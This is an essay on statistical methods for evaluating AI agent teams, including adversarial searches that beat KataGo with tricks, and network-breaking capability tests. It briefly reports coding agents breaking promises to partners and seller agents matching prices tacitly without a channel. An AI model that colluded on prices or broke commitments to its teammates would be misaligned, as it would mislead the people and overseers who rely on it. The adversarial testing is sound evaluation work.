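
### What to fix before the first run

Testers should write down the rules of the game before they start. The table lists the rules for the two-door game in which agent a sees the guard and can message agent b.

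| To fix | Example |
|---|---|
| The goal | Both agents go through the same unwatched door within five minutes |
| The team | Agents a and b, two copies of one model version, with fixed prompts |
| What each member sees | a sees where the guard is, b doesn't |
| Messages | a may send b one message, which arrives 80% of the time |
| The opponent | A guard who picks a door before the run and stays there |
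| The budget | 20,000 tokens per agent, and 100 runs for each position of the guard |

The goal should include a deadline and a required success rate. Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues write such goals as formulas in *Towards Probabilistic Strategic Timed CTL* (2026). In their example, a controller has to get two particular trains through a tunnel by a set time with a probability of at least 0.8. A memoryless controller can do this only if it picks trains at random, with suitable probabilities. Their program took a fraction of a second to establish this for two trains. With more than five, it returned no probabilities, so for anything as complicated as a computer network, testers have to estimate from runs.

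To describe the team, Carro and colleagues ask testers to record the system's name and version and whether anyone has fine-tuned it. The description should also include the harness. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave three language models a harness that described each poker situation and supplied expert advice. The models lost 49–61% less to a very strong poker program than they had with a plain prompt, so a report that named only the model could be wrong about its losses by a factor of two.

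The budget limits both the agents and the tester. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a poker test of language models, reports that 5,000 hands cost about $3 with the cheapest model and $1,915 with the most expensive, which took 636 hours. Comparing a team with a single agent also requires giving both the same token budget.

### Success at least once and success every time

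If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. For a team that succeeds 60% of the time, five runs give

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 and 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08.

Two testers could correctly report that this team nearly always completes the task and that it hardly ever does, because they measured different things.

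Testers don't know p, and putting an estimate of it into pᵏ gives too high a figure on average. A better estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if six of ten runs succeed, the estimate of p is 0.6, and 0.6⁵ is about 0.08. But only 6 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain no failure, which gives an estimate of about 0.02.

Runs aren't always independent, either. Suppose the team succeeds exactly when the guard is on the right, the guard is there with probability 0.6, and the guard doesn't move between runs. Then five runs either all succeed or all fail, so both figures are 0.6.

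Even the best models are less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries they solved every family at least once. Counting only the families that a model got right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, lowered the average for these five to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the at-least-once score and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

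The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so models are probably more consistent on easy questions in general than on these. But each exam question takes only one answer, while an agent team may need dozens of correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 independent steps without an error only 36% of the time.

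### The chance baseline

A success rate is hard to interpret without the chance baseline, which is the success rate of agents that choose at random among the available actions. In the two-door game, this baseline is 1/2 without a guard and 1/4 with one. For a more complicated task, the simplest way to estimate it is to run random agents in the same harness and measure how often they succeed.

Random agents can be too easy to beat. Provost and colleagues' random poker player lost 285 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand), while a player that folded at every opportunity lost only 65. GPT-4 lost 136, less than half as much as the random player but more than twice as much as the one that folded. Random agents can also be too weak a baseline in a security test, because random typing would almost never break into anything and nearly any agent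 would beat it. Testers should therefore add a few simple rules as further baselines. For the two-door game without a guard, an obvious one is "take the first door listed", which always succeeds if both agents get the same list.

### How sure a tester can be

Suppose a team succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and the chance baseline is 50%. With p̂ for the observed rate and n for the number of runs, a common 95% interval for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

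[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval here runs from 0.50 to 0.69, and its lower end, 0.502, is just above the baseline. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, also standard, has a lower end of 0.497, just below the baseline. When the conclusion that the team beat chance depends on the choice of formula, the tester needs more runs. With 240 successes in 400 runs, the Wilson interval narrows to 0.55–0.65.

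Some published match results are much stronger evidence than others. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their program beat the two strongest human players of a strategy game with hidden information by 189–67 and 32–18. The first result gives an interval of 0.68–0.79 for the program's win rate, and the second gives 0.50–0.76, which alone would barely rule out an even match.

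The smaller the difference a tester is looking for, the more runs they need. Once a guard has learned a team's habits, five runs leave little doubt about whether two agents always go left or follow a secret signal, because a pair with a signal has only a 1/32 chance of failing all five. To have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 41% from one of 50%, a tester needs about 240 runs.

A team with no failures in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate f of nearly 3%, because the probability of 100 runs without a failure, (1 − f)¹⁰⁰, only falls to 0.05 when f reaches 0.0295. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on f at 95% confidence is approximately 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand at that confidence takes about 3,000 such runs.

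The same limit applies to the success rate of a team that fails every time, and it should worry a safety tester more in that case. If the success rate were 2.95%, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

Intervals can also mislead when testers choose what to report after seeing the results. If they try 20 prompts for 100 runs each, and the team's true success rate is 50% with every prompt, the best prompt will typically score about 59%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of runs and scoring it on a fresh set.

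Stopping early causes a similar error. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated testers who kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result. When there was no real difference, these testers still reported one 61% of the time. One remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance, as *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) did for a card game, though 1,000 games still left a margin of three percentage points either way. Another is to use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. Testers can then check the results as often as they like and stop at any point.

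### Scores for each hidden state

Suppose only a can see the guard, and b always guesses left. The team fails whenever the guard is on the left and can always succeed when the guard is on the right. Its average therefore depends on how often the tester places the guard on each side. The average is 50% if the two positions are equally common, but 80% if the guard is on the right in 80 runs out of 100.

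The table gives the success rate for each position, assuming that a always takes the best door. In the last two rows, a's message arrives 80% of the time.

| What b does | Guard on the left | Guard on the right | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows the message, or else goes left | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
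| Follows the message, or else tosses a coin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An average hides the difference between the first two rows and the difference between the last two. Testers should therefore choose the hidden states deliberately, run the team in each one, and publish every rate.

Some language models behave like the agent in the first row. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three fairly small models on five games with hidden information, including simple forms of poker and Liar's Dice. It examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which a near-perfect player would vary its action. With random sampling turned off, the model's action never depended on the state in 10 of these combinations and always depended on it in only 8. When the models had a memory of earlier play, the share of constant actions fell in 9 of the 13 cases the researchers could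 test.

Splitting the runs among states leaves fewer for each, which makes each score noisier, and the lowest of several noisy scores usually underestimates the team's true success rate in its worst state. If a team's true success rate is one half in each of ten states and it gets 20 runs in each, its lowest score will typically be about a third. A tester who suspects that one state is harder than the rest should run that state again and estimate its success rate from the new runs alone.

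Whether a tester needs to correct for the number of states depends on the claim. No correction is needed to show that a team succeeds at least 40% of the time in every state, as long as each state's own interval lies above 0.4. A tester who wants to show that the team falls below 40% in some state does need to correct, because with enough states one will look bad by chance.

Testers can only do this for states they know about. In a real network, the hidden state might include which software has a flaw and which administrator is on holiday, and nobody can list every combination. Testers can still group the possibilities by the features likely to matter to the team, and deliberately vary those features.

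### Matched deals

Some of the luck cancels out when two teams face the same conditions. In duplicate bridge, every pair in a competition plays the same deals, so nobody wins just by holding better cards. Testers of AI teams can do the same by giving both teams identical guard positions, files and lost messages.

If X and Y are the two teams' scores in a matched run, the variance of the difference is

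Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The last term is zero when the teams face unrelated conditions and large when the same conditions are hard for both. Suppose half the networks in a test are easy and half are hard. Team A breaks into 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and team B breaks into 90% and 10%. Giving both teams the same networks, instead of separate random ones, reduces the variance of the difference from 0.49 to 0.25 per pair of runs, so the tester needs about half as many runs to find out which team is better.

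Matching helps with comparisons, such as whether a message channel improves a team, but does little for the score of one team by itself.

### Taking luck out of the score

Poker researchers had a strong reason to go further. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. According to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), the result was still only on the edge of statistical significance because so much depends on the cards.

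Their method, AIVAT, adjusts each score for the luck involved. It needs a value function, which is any rule for estimating how good a situation is. Whenever something random happens with known probabilities, the tester adds a correction:

(average estimated value over everything that could have happened) − (estimated value of what did happen).

A player dealt good cards therefore loses some points, and a player dealt bad cards gains some. The average correction is zero for any value function, so the corrected score is right on average even if the estimates are poor, though better estimates remove more of the luck.

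Earlier methods corrected for luck in the cards. AIVAT also corrects for a player's own random choices if the tester knows the probabilities behind them. It then averages over the private cards the player might have held, because the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same.

The two-door game illustrates the corrections. Agent a's message arrives 80% of the time, and b tosses a coin if it doesn't. The team's chance of success is 1 if the message arrives and 0.5 if it is lost, so beforehand it is 0.9.

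| What happened | Raw score | Correction for the message | Correction for the coin | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message arrived | 1 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | none | 0.9 |
| Message lost, b guessed right | 1 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Message lost, b guessed wrong | 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 | 0.9 |

Every run gives the right answer here because the value function is perfect and the tester knows all the probabilities. In full-scale poker, with rough estimates and only one player's strategy known, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by about two thirds, so a tester needs about a tenth as many hands. Li, Chen and Huang found that AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54 on 71,439 hands played by language-model agents in 15 configurations.

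The correction can reverse a conclusion. The poker program Pluribus lost chips overall in its best-known experiment against professionals, but analysis with AIVAT showed that it was superhuman (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*).

Kim and Sandholm also show how the method can be abused. Using the hands from that same experiment, they tuned the value function until the corrected scores varied as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to be winning more than 2 big blinds per hand. Players regard 0.1 as immense, and the players can't all be winning, since one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning for statistical significance instead, Kim and Sandholm could "prove" either that a player had won or that the same player had lost. They advise fixing the value function before looking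 at the data. Li, Chen and Huang show that the value function can keep learning during a test, provided that the version used for each game has learned only from earlier games.

Testers of an AI team know the probabilities they set themselves, such as how often a message gets lost. They may not know how likely the agents were to choose each action, in which case they can correct only for luck in the environment. They should also apply the corrections separately for each hidden state, such as each position of the guard. If they treat the guard's position as luck too, the corrected score will estimate the average well but won't show the worst case.

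### Why a fixed opponent can only overstate the guarantee

Whichever opponent a tester picks, a team's true success rate against it can't be lower than its rate against the worst possible opponent. Sampling error aside, a test with a fixed opponent can therefore overstate what the team's strategy guarantees but can't understate it. (The score may still be below what the best available strategy could guarantee, if the agents play badly.)

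A test against a perfect opponent can still miss a weakness, as when a guard who tosses a coin faces two agents that always go left. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even on average against a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability, so someone who always plays rock scores as well as an expert.

Provost and colleagues use this example to explain a limit of their benchmark. Their poker program plays close to perfectly but doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it punishes moves that are bad in themselves, but not good moves made too often or too predictably. The best language model they tested, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. They suspect an adaptive opponent could win much more, because the models vary their play too little. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 made a second raise only with the very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know when to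 fold.

Exploitability measures this weakness. A team's exploitability is the success probability that the best available strategy guarantees, minus the success probability of the team's own strategy against its worst opponent. Two agents that share a secret signal could guarantee 1/2, but if they always go left, a guard who knows this holds them to 0, so their exploitability is 1/2. Two copies that choose independently and each go left 90% of the time have an exploitability of 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24.

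### Searching for the best response

The opponent that does most damage to a particular strategy is called the best response to it. In small games a program can calculate it exactly. In larger ones, testers have to search:

1. Freeze the team, including its model version, prompts and harness.
2. Let a defender play against it many times, with a reward whenever the team fails.
3. Stop when the defender no longer improves or the budget runs out.
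4. Freeze the defender and score the team against it in fresh runs.

The team's score against any defender found this way is an upper limit on what the team's strategy guarantees, because a better defender might lower the score further.

The best-known search of this kind targeted Go programs. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest Go program that anyone could download, far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position to get its moves, but couldn't see inside it.

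Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which tricked KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% of games against an unpatched KataGo that searched ten million positions per move.

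Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A tester who ranked opponents by general strength would have excluded both adversaries as too weak.

KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Another adversary won 91% of games with a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

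The researchers tried two more defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns to learn from each other for nine rounds, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computing power still won 81% of games. In the other, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, which also lost to ring attacks.

In a dangerous-capability test, the AI team corresponds to KataGo and the defender to the adversary. A team might break through every defence on a tester's list but fail nine times in ten against a defender that had practised against it, even if that defender wasn't good at security in general.

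### Recent tests in games with hidden information

Many researchers still measure strength by results against one or a few well-known opponents. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), the program Ataraxos beat the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. This was the first superhuman result in the game. Beating a champion is stronger evidence than beating a fixed program because a champion can adapt during a match, but no human can practise against a program for millions of games.

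*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses both kinds of test on Solly, its program for the bidding game Liar's Poker. Solly won 55% of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers also trained new agents to beat successive versions of Solly, which better indicates how it would do against an opponent who had studied it.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, agents that were closely matched in head-to-head play were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, so anyone comparing them only head-to-head would have thought the choice made little difference.

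Kingston and colleagues used four opponents that each punish different mistakes, and scored every decision as well as the result. At each decision, they also asked the model in a separate call what it thought the opponent was holding, and checked whether its action was a best response to that stated belief. The models put 39–53% of their probability on best responses, compared with 36–38% for random choice. So when these models won a hand, it was often for reasons other than acting on their stated beliefs. However, the belief and the action came from separate calls, and the models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters.

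*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found a similar gap between knowing and doing in three kinds of poker. Kingston and colleagues also cite an audit of agents playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them. The auditors showed each agent a ranking of the other players, but the agents chose the top-ranked player only about 21% of the time.

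### If the true worst case is out of reach

One might object that nobody can ever measure the guarantee, because there are too many possible defenders to try and the next one might always be worse for the team.

In small games, testers can estimate the worst case directly. The guard in the two-door game has only two strategies that need checking, left and right, so a hundred runs against each are enough to estimate the worst case as accurately as any other success rate. This also works in larger tests if the defender has a short list of options, such as which of six alarms to switch on.

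Where the list is too long, testers can report how hard they looked. Tseng and colleagues measure the robustness of a Go program by the computing power it takes to train an adversary that beats it. When they let their most heavily defended program search four times as many positions per move, an equally successful attack took slightly more than four times as much computing power. A report on an AI team could say, for example, that the best of five defenders, each trained on 1,000 runs, held the team to 38 successes in 100 new runs, an estimated success rate of 0.29 to 0.48. Anyone with more resources can then try to lower that figure, though real defenders have limited resources too.

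A search that finds nothing is weak evidence on its own, because it may have got stuck. During the nine rounds of training, three of the improved Go programs seemed to resist their adversaries, but the final adversary, which had trained for longer, beat all three. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* reports only one search for each defence, so its 28-point difference may partly reflect luck in those searches. Running several searches from different starting points and plotting the team's score against search effort would show whether the score had levelled off or was still falling when each search stopped.

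## How far AI teams fall short of perfect coordination

Testers can estimate what a team might achieve without running the team. They give one agent everything the members know between them, let it make all the members' moves, and record its pooled-information score. The coordination gap is a score that assumes perfect coordination, such as this one, minus the real team's score. If the single agent succeeds 90% of the time and the team 60% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points.

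An ideal player with all the information could never do worse than a team, because it could make the same moves. Language models aren't ideal players, so several agents sometimes beat one agent that has the same information, which makes the measured gap negative.

### Four assumptions behind the gap

A tester who replaces a team with one agent assumes that the team's members pool their knowledge, follow one agreed plan, lose no information when they communicate and know how their partners behave. For each assumption, the table gives a comparison that isolates it.

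| Assumption | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Pooled knowledge | Every member has all the facts, or each has only its own share |
| One agreed plan | One agent does the whole job, or several agents that all see everything divide it up on the same total budget |
| Lossless messages | The agent that makes the final decision reads the original facts, or reads only its teammates' messages |
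| Familiar partners | An agent works with a copy of itself, or with an agent that somebody else developed |

How much of the gap each assumption accounts for depends on the order in which the tester drops them. Take the two-door game in which only agent a sees the guard. One agent making both moves would always succeed. Suppose a's messages arrive 80% of the time and b tosses a coin when it hears nothing, which brings the pair down to 90%. Suppose also that a and b come from different developers, and that a quarter of such pairs read the message in opposite ways, which sends b to the watched door. The pair then succeeds with probability

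0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

In this order, lost messages account for 10 points of the gap and unfamiliar partners for 20. A tester who introduced the unfamiliar partner first, with a perfect channel, would measure 75% and attribute 25 points to unfamiliar partners and only 5 to lost messages.

### Two halves of a map

Fitting scattered facts together can be difficult even for one agent. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separate this difficulty from that of working with somebody else. They tested 32 models on small mazes, drawn as grids of symbols, under three conditions:

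- one agent with the full map;
- one agent with two copies of the map, each hiding about half the cells, which together show everything;
- two copies of the agent with one of these half-maps each, which have to agree on every move.

Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, including some that solved almost every maze by themselves. About a third of the models did clearly worse with two half-maps than with the full map even when working alone, so problems with teamwork explain only part of their drop in pairs.

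Some pairs never agreed on what their words meant. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mistake at first.

A good opening message prevents much of this. In Davidson and colleagues' example, OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system and asking for the cells it couldn't see. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In a sample exchange that GPT-4.1 mini began, o3 copied its partner's vaguer style. Pairs of weak models also did much better when o3 wrote only the opening message for one of them, even though o3 had seen only half the map and so couldn't have given them the solution.

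### Shared facts that favour the wrong answer

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everybody knows favour a wrong option, and each member holds facts that the others lack. The group can see which option is right only by combining these facts. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced such tasks in 1985. Groups of people often fail them because they mostly discuss what they all already know.

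Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, present HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for AI teams. In one of them, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one more fact:

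- the river is just below the bridge to West City;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. The agents don't know that their information differs.

On three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 scored 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3% in the same three conditions. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, agents averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

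This 50-point gap doesn't predict the gap on an ordinary task, because the researchers wanted problems that no agent can solve without sharing information. A program wrote most of the tasks, and they kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually got right with all the facts and usually got wrong with one agent's share.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with newer models in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy, in 400 decisions per model. The majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 17–36% of the time in groups running on the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

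A group that tossed one coin would be right half the time. Most of these teams were right less often than that because the shared facts misled them.

### Getting agents to mention what they know

The agents in HiddenBench could use the deciding facts but often failed to mention them. Li and colleagues showed this on 18 of the tasks by attaching everything each agent knew to its first message, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%.

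Simply asking for the facts worked less well. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored only 46.7% when prompted to share all information. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20, perhaps because the agents reinforced each other's wrong conclusion. Discussion also helped larger groups less. It added 35 points with three agents but less than one point with seven, although most group sizes had only a handful of tasks.

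Other tasks can have a different bottleneck. According to *PerspectiveGap* (2026), agents in another benchmark, Silo-Bench, may exchange enough information but still fail to combine it into a correct answer.

A better discussion format closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong in each of two rounds. Each agent then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, even though the agents weren't told that they knew different things.

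*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that follows the discussion and chooses the next step. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, ask a dissenter to explain itself, request new evidence, or bring in the agent that has contributed least. On HiddenBench, the average score across 12 models rose from 26% when agents took turns to 83% with the best controller. Agents that had all the facts but couldn't discuss them averaged 70%.

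With the best controller for each model, the teams matched or beat the fully informed agents on 11 of the 12 models. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, because the method tries every available intervention before each step. Still, a team that looks poor at sharing information in free discussion may do very well after a change to the harness.

### What the messages leave out

Even agents that try to share everything can lose information through the format of their messages. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the connectors match, whichever type it saw. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can find out whether the connectors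 match by telling each other the types.

They measure the loss as

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where Y is the correct answer, S is what all the agents know, U is what they know privately and P is the set of probabilities they report. H is the uncertainty that remains about Y. In the connector example, Δ is one bit, which is the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. The calculation assumes that every agent reports its probability perfectly, so it isolates the format from mistakes by the sender. In a series of nine sensor tasks, Δ closely matched the penalty that teams of a 27-billion-parameter model paid for reporting probabilities.

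Agents can also choose the wrong facts to send. In another test, one agent had an error code and another had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. With 64 tokens for messages, the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the agent with the manual sent as much of it as would fit. The team answered all 100 when the other agent first sent the code in a request. A more compact format made the request unnecessary, because the whole manual then fitted into the message. Asking first also didn't help a smaller model, Gemma, which left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

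Finally, the recipient may misuse the information it receives. With a manual of 1,024 entries in the compact format, the final agent had the whole manual but still got 3 of 25 questions wrong. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much reasoning. A tester who saw only the errors might have blamed the message channel, but improving the channel would not have helped.

### Work that one agent could do alone

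*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures what it also calls the coordination gap on 652 programming tasks. Each task is to add two features to the same program. In the team version, two agents add one feature each and can message each other as they work. In the solo version, one agent adds both.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate for one agent working alone. Messages between the agents reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partners were doing. Each agent saw only its own feature, so the gap between pairs and single agents reflects both missing information and trouble dividing the work.

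In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across nine models and six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. The best kind of team raised the average score in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because several agents could follow different lines of research at once. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, and the worst kind lowered the average from 56.8% to 17%.

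A Minecraft example shows why teams fall short. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team used one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything the task still required. With a fixed token budget, each team member also gets fewer tokens, so some of the loss would occur even if the agents never misunderstood each other.

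Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower the score when a single agent alone already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. I would treat that figure as a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores.

They also report that mistakes spread much more when agents work separately and nobody checks the results. By a measure of extra work in the agents' logs, separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a lead agent checked their work. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

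Token use also limits team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in application-development tasks, agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic tested much larger teams on a project whose parts depended on each other. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. The prompt made little difference, whether it only told the agents to form teams, prescribed the types of team, or put one agent in charge as chief executive.

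The researchers measured the share of the agents' proposed code changes that were merged into the main version of the game. This share fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because their agents hardly worked together. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. For each file an agent had worked on, the researchers took the fraction written by others, then averaged these fractions, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more of the code. An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another would score

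(1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.13.

With both of these models, the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files, so there were few opportunities for conflict. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

The merge rate alone would therefore have been misleading, since agents can merge every change by never touching anyone else's work. It is also a poor measure of the result's quality. All the swarms produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste, which better coordination wouldn't fix.

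### What identical copies do

Copies of the same model are bad at dividing work, though they easily make matching choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, even though they could have invented any name. The coordination index, a measure of tacit coordination, is the chance that two agents picked at random made the same choice, and here it was at least 35%.

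The same thing happened when Anthropic asked the agents in a swarm to work together while each created something impressive of its own. More than half of them built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light). Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, though they could have warned each other.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, which is sensible for one agent but useless when every agent does it. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

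Conformity can also help agents reach a common outcome. When Anthropic had several agents compete as sellers, they matched each other's prices to the penny using only a public list, even after the researchers had removed their direct channels. A tester therefore can't tell from messages alone whether a group is working as a team.

Similar agents also make poor backups for each other. Suppose an agent overlooks a particular flaw 20% of the time. Five agents that make independent mistakes would all overlook it only 0.03% of the time, but five copies that always make the same mistakes would all overlook it 20% of the time, no better than one agent. Real copies fall somewhere in between. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different contexts and won't all run on the same model.

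### Playing with strangers

Most of these teams consisted of copies of one model. Researchers have often tested the assumption of familiar partners with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order.

Programs that learn Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves can score almost perfectly with those copies but poorly with other partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), one such program averaged 24.5 points with itself. Programs from separate runs of the same training averaged 15.6 with each other, because each run could invent its own code for hints. They averaged only 4.0 with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions human players use.

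Researchers responded with training methods that discourage private codes. Other-Play, from 2020, trains programs to avoid conventions that depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. Off-belief learning, from 2021, restricts what programs can infer from their partners' past moves. One version of off-belief learning scored 23.8 when programs from separate training runs played together, but only 5.2 when they played with Will-Hanabi, which follows human conventions.

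Language models offered another approach, because they can read the conventions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) gave models the rules, a set of human conventions and the current state of the game, and asked them to choose each move. Models that have read the rules can still fail to coordinate. In a small version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that most failures came from mismatched assumptions. For example, one player might assume that every card a hint points to should be played, when their partner hadn't meant that.

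In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues had newer models write programs that play the game. The models had up to two hours to test and improve each program, but couldn't see the programs from other runs. Without conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.5 when paired across separate runs and 14.9 when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot. With a written description of the human conventions, they scored 20.3 with the bot, close to the 21.1 the bot scores with a copy of itself.

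The programs still played worse with their own kind than the best neural networks did. Chirra and colleagues therefore trained networks partly to imitate a program written by GPT-6 Astra. These networks scored 24.1 when networks from separate training runs played together, and 22.0 when paired with the bot Will-Hanabi, which is higher than the bot's score with itself.

Programs written by different models also worked well together in the cooking game Overcooked V2 and the memory game Yokai. In one version of Yokai, programs that Fable 5.1 wrote separately averaged 6.9 points, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people, although the human average comes from only 25 games.

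The models may have seen some of these games during training. However, GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard Overcooked V2 kitchens, and its programs still beat every earlier method the researchers compared. The models also did well in two new kitchens. Still, their shared training may help them settle on the same conventions, much as a common culture helps strangers do so.

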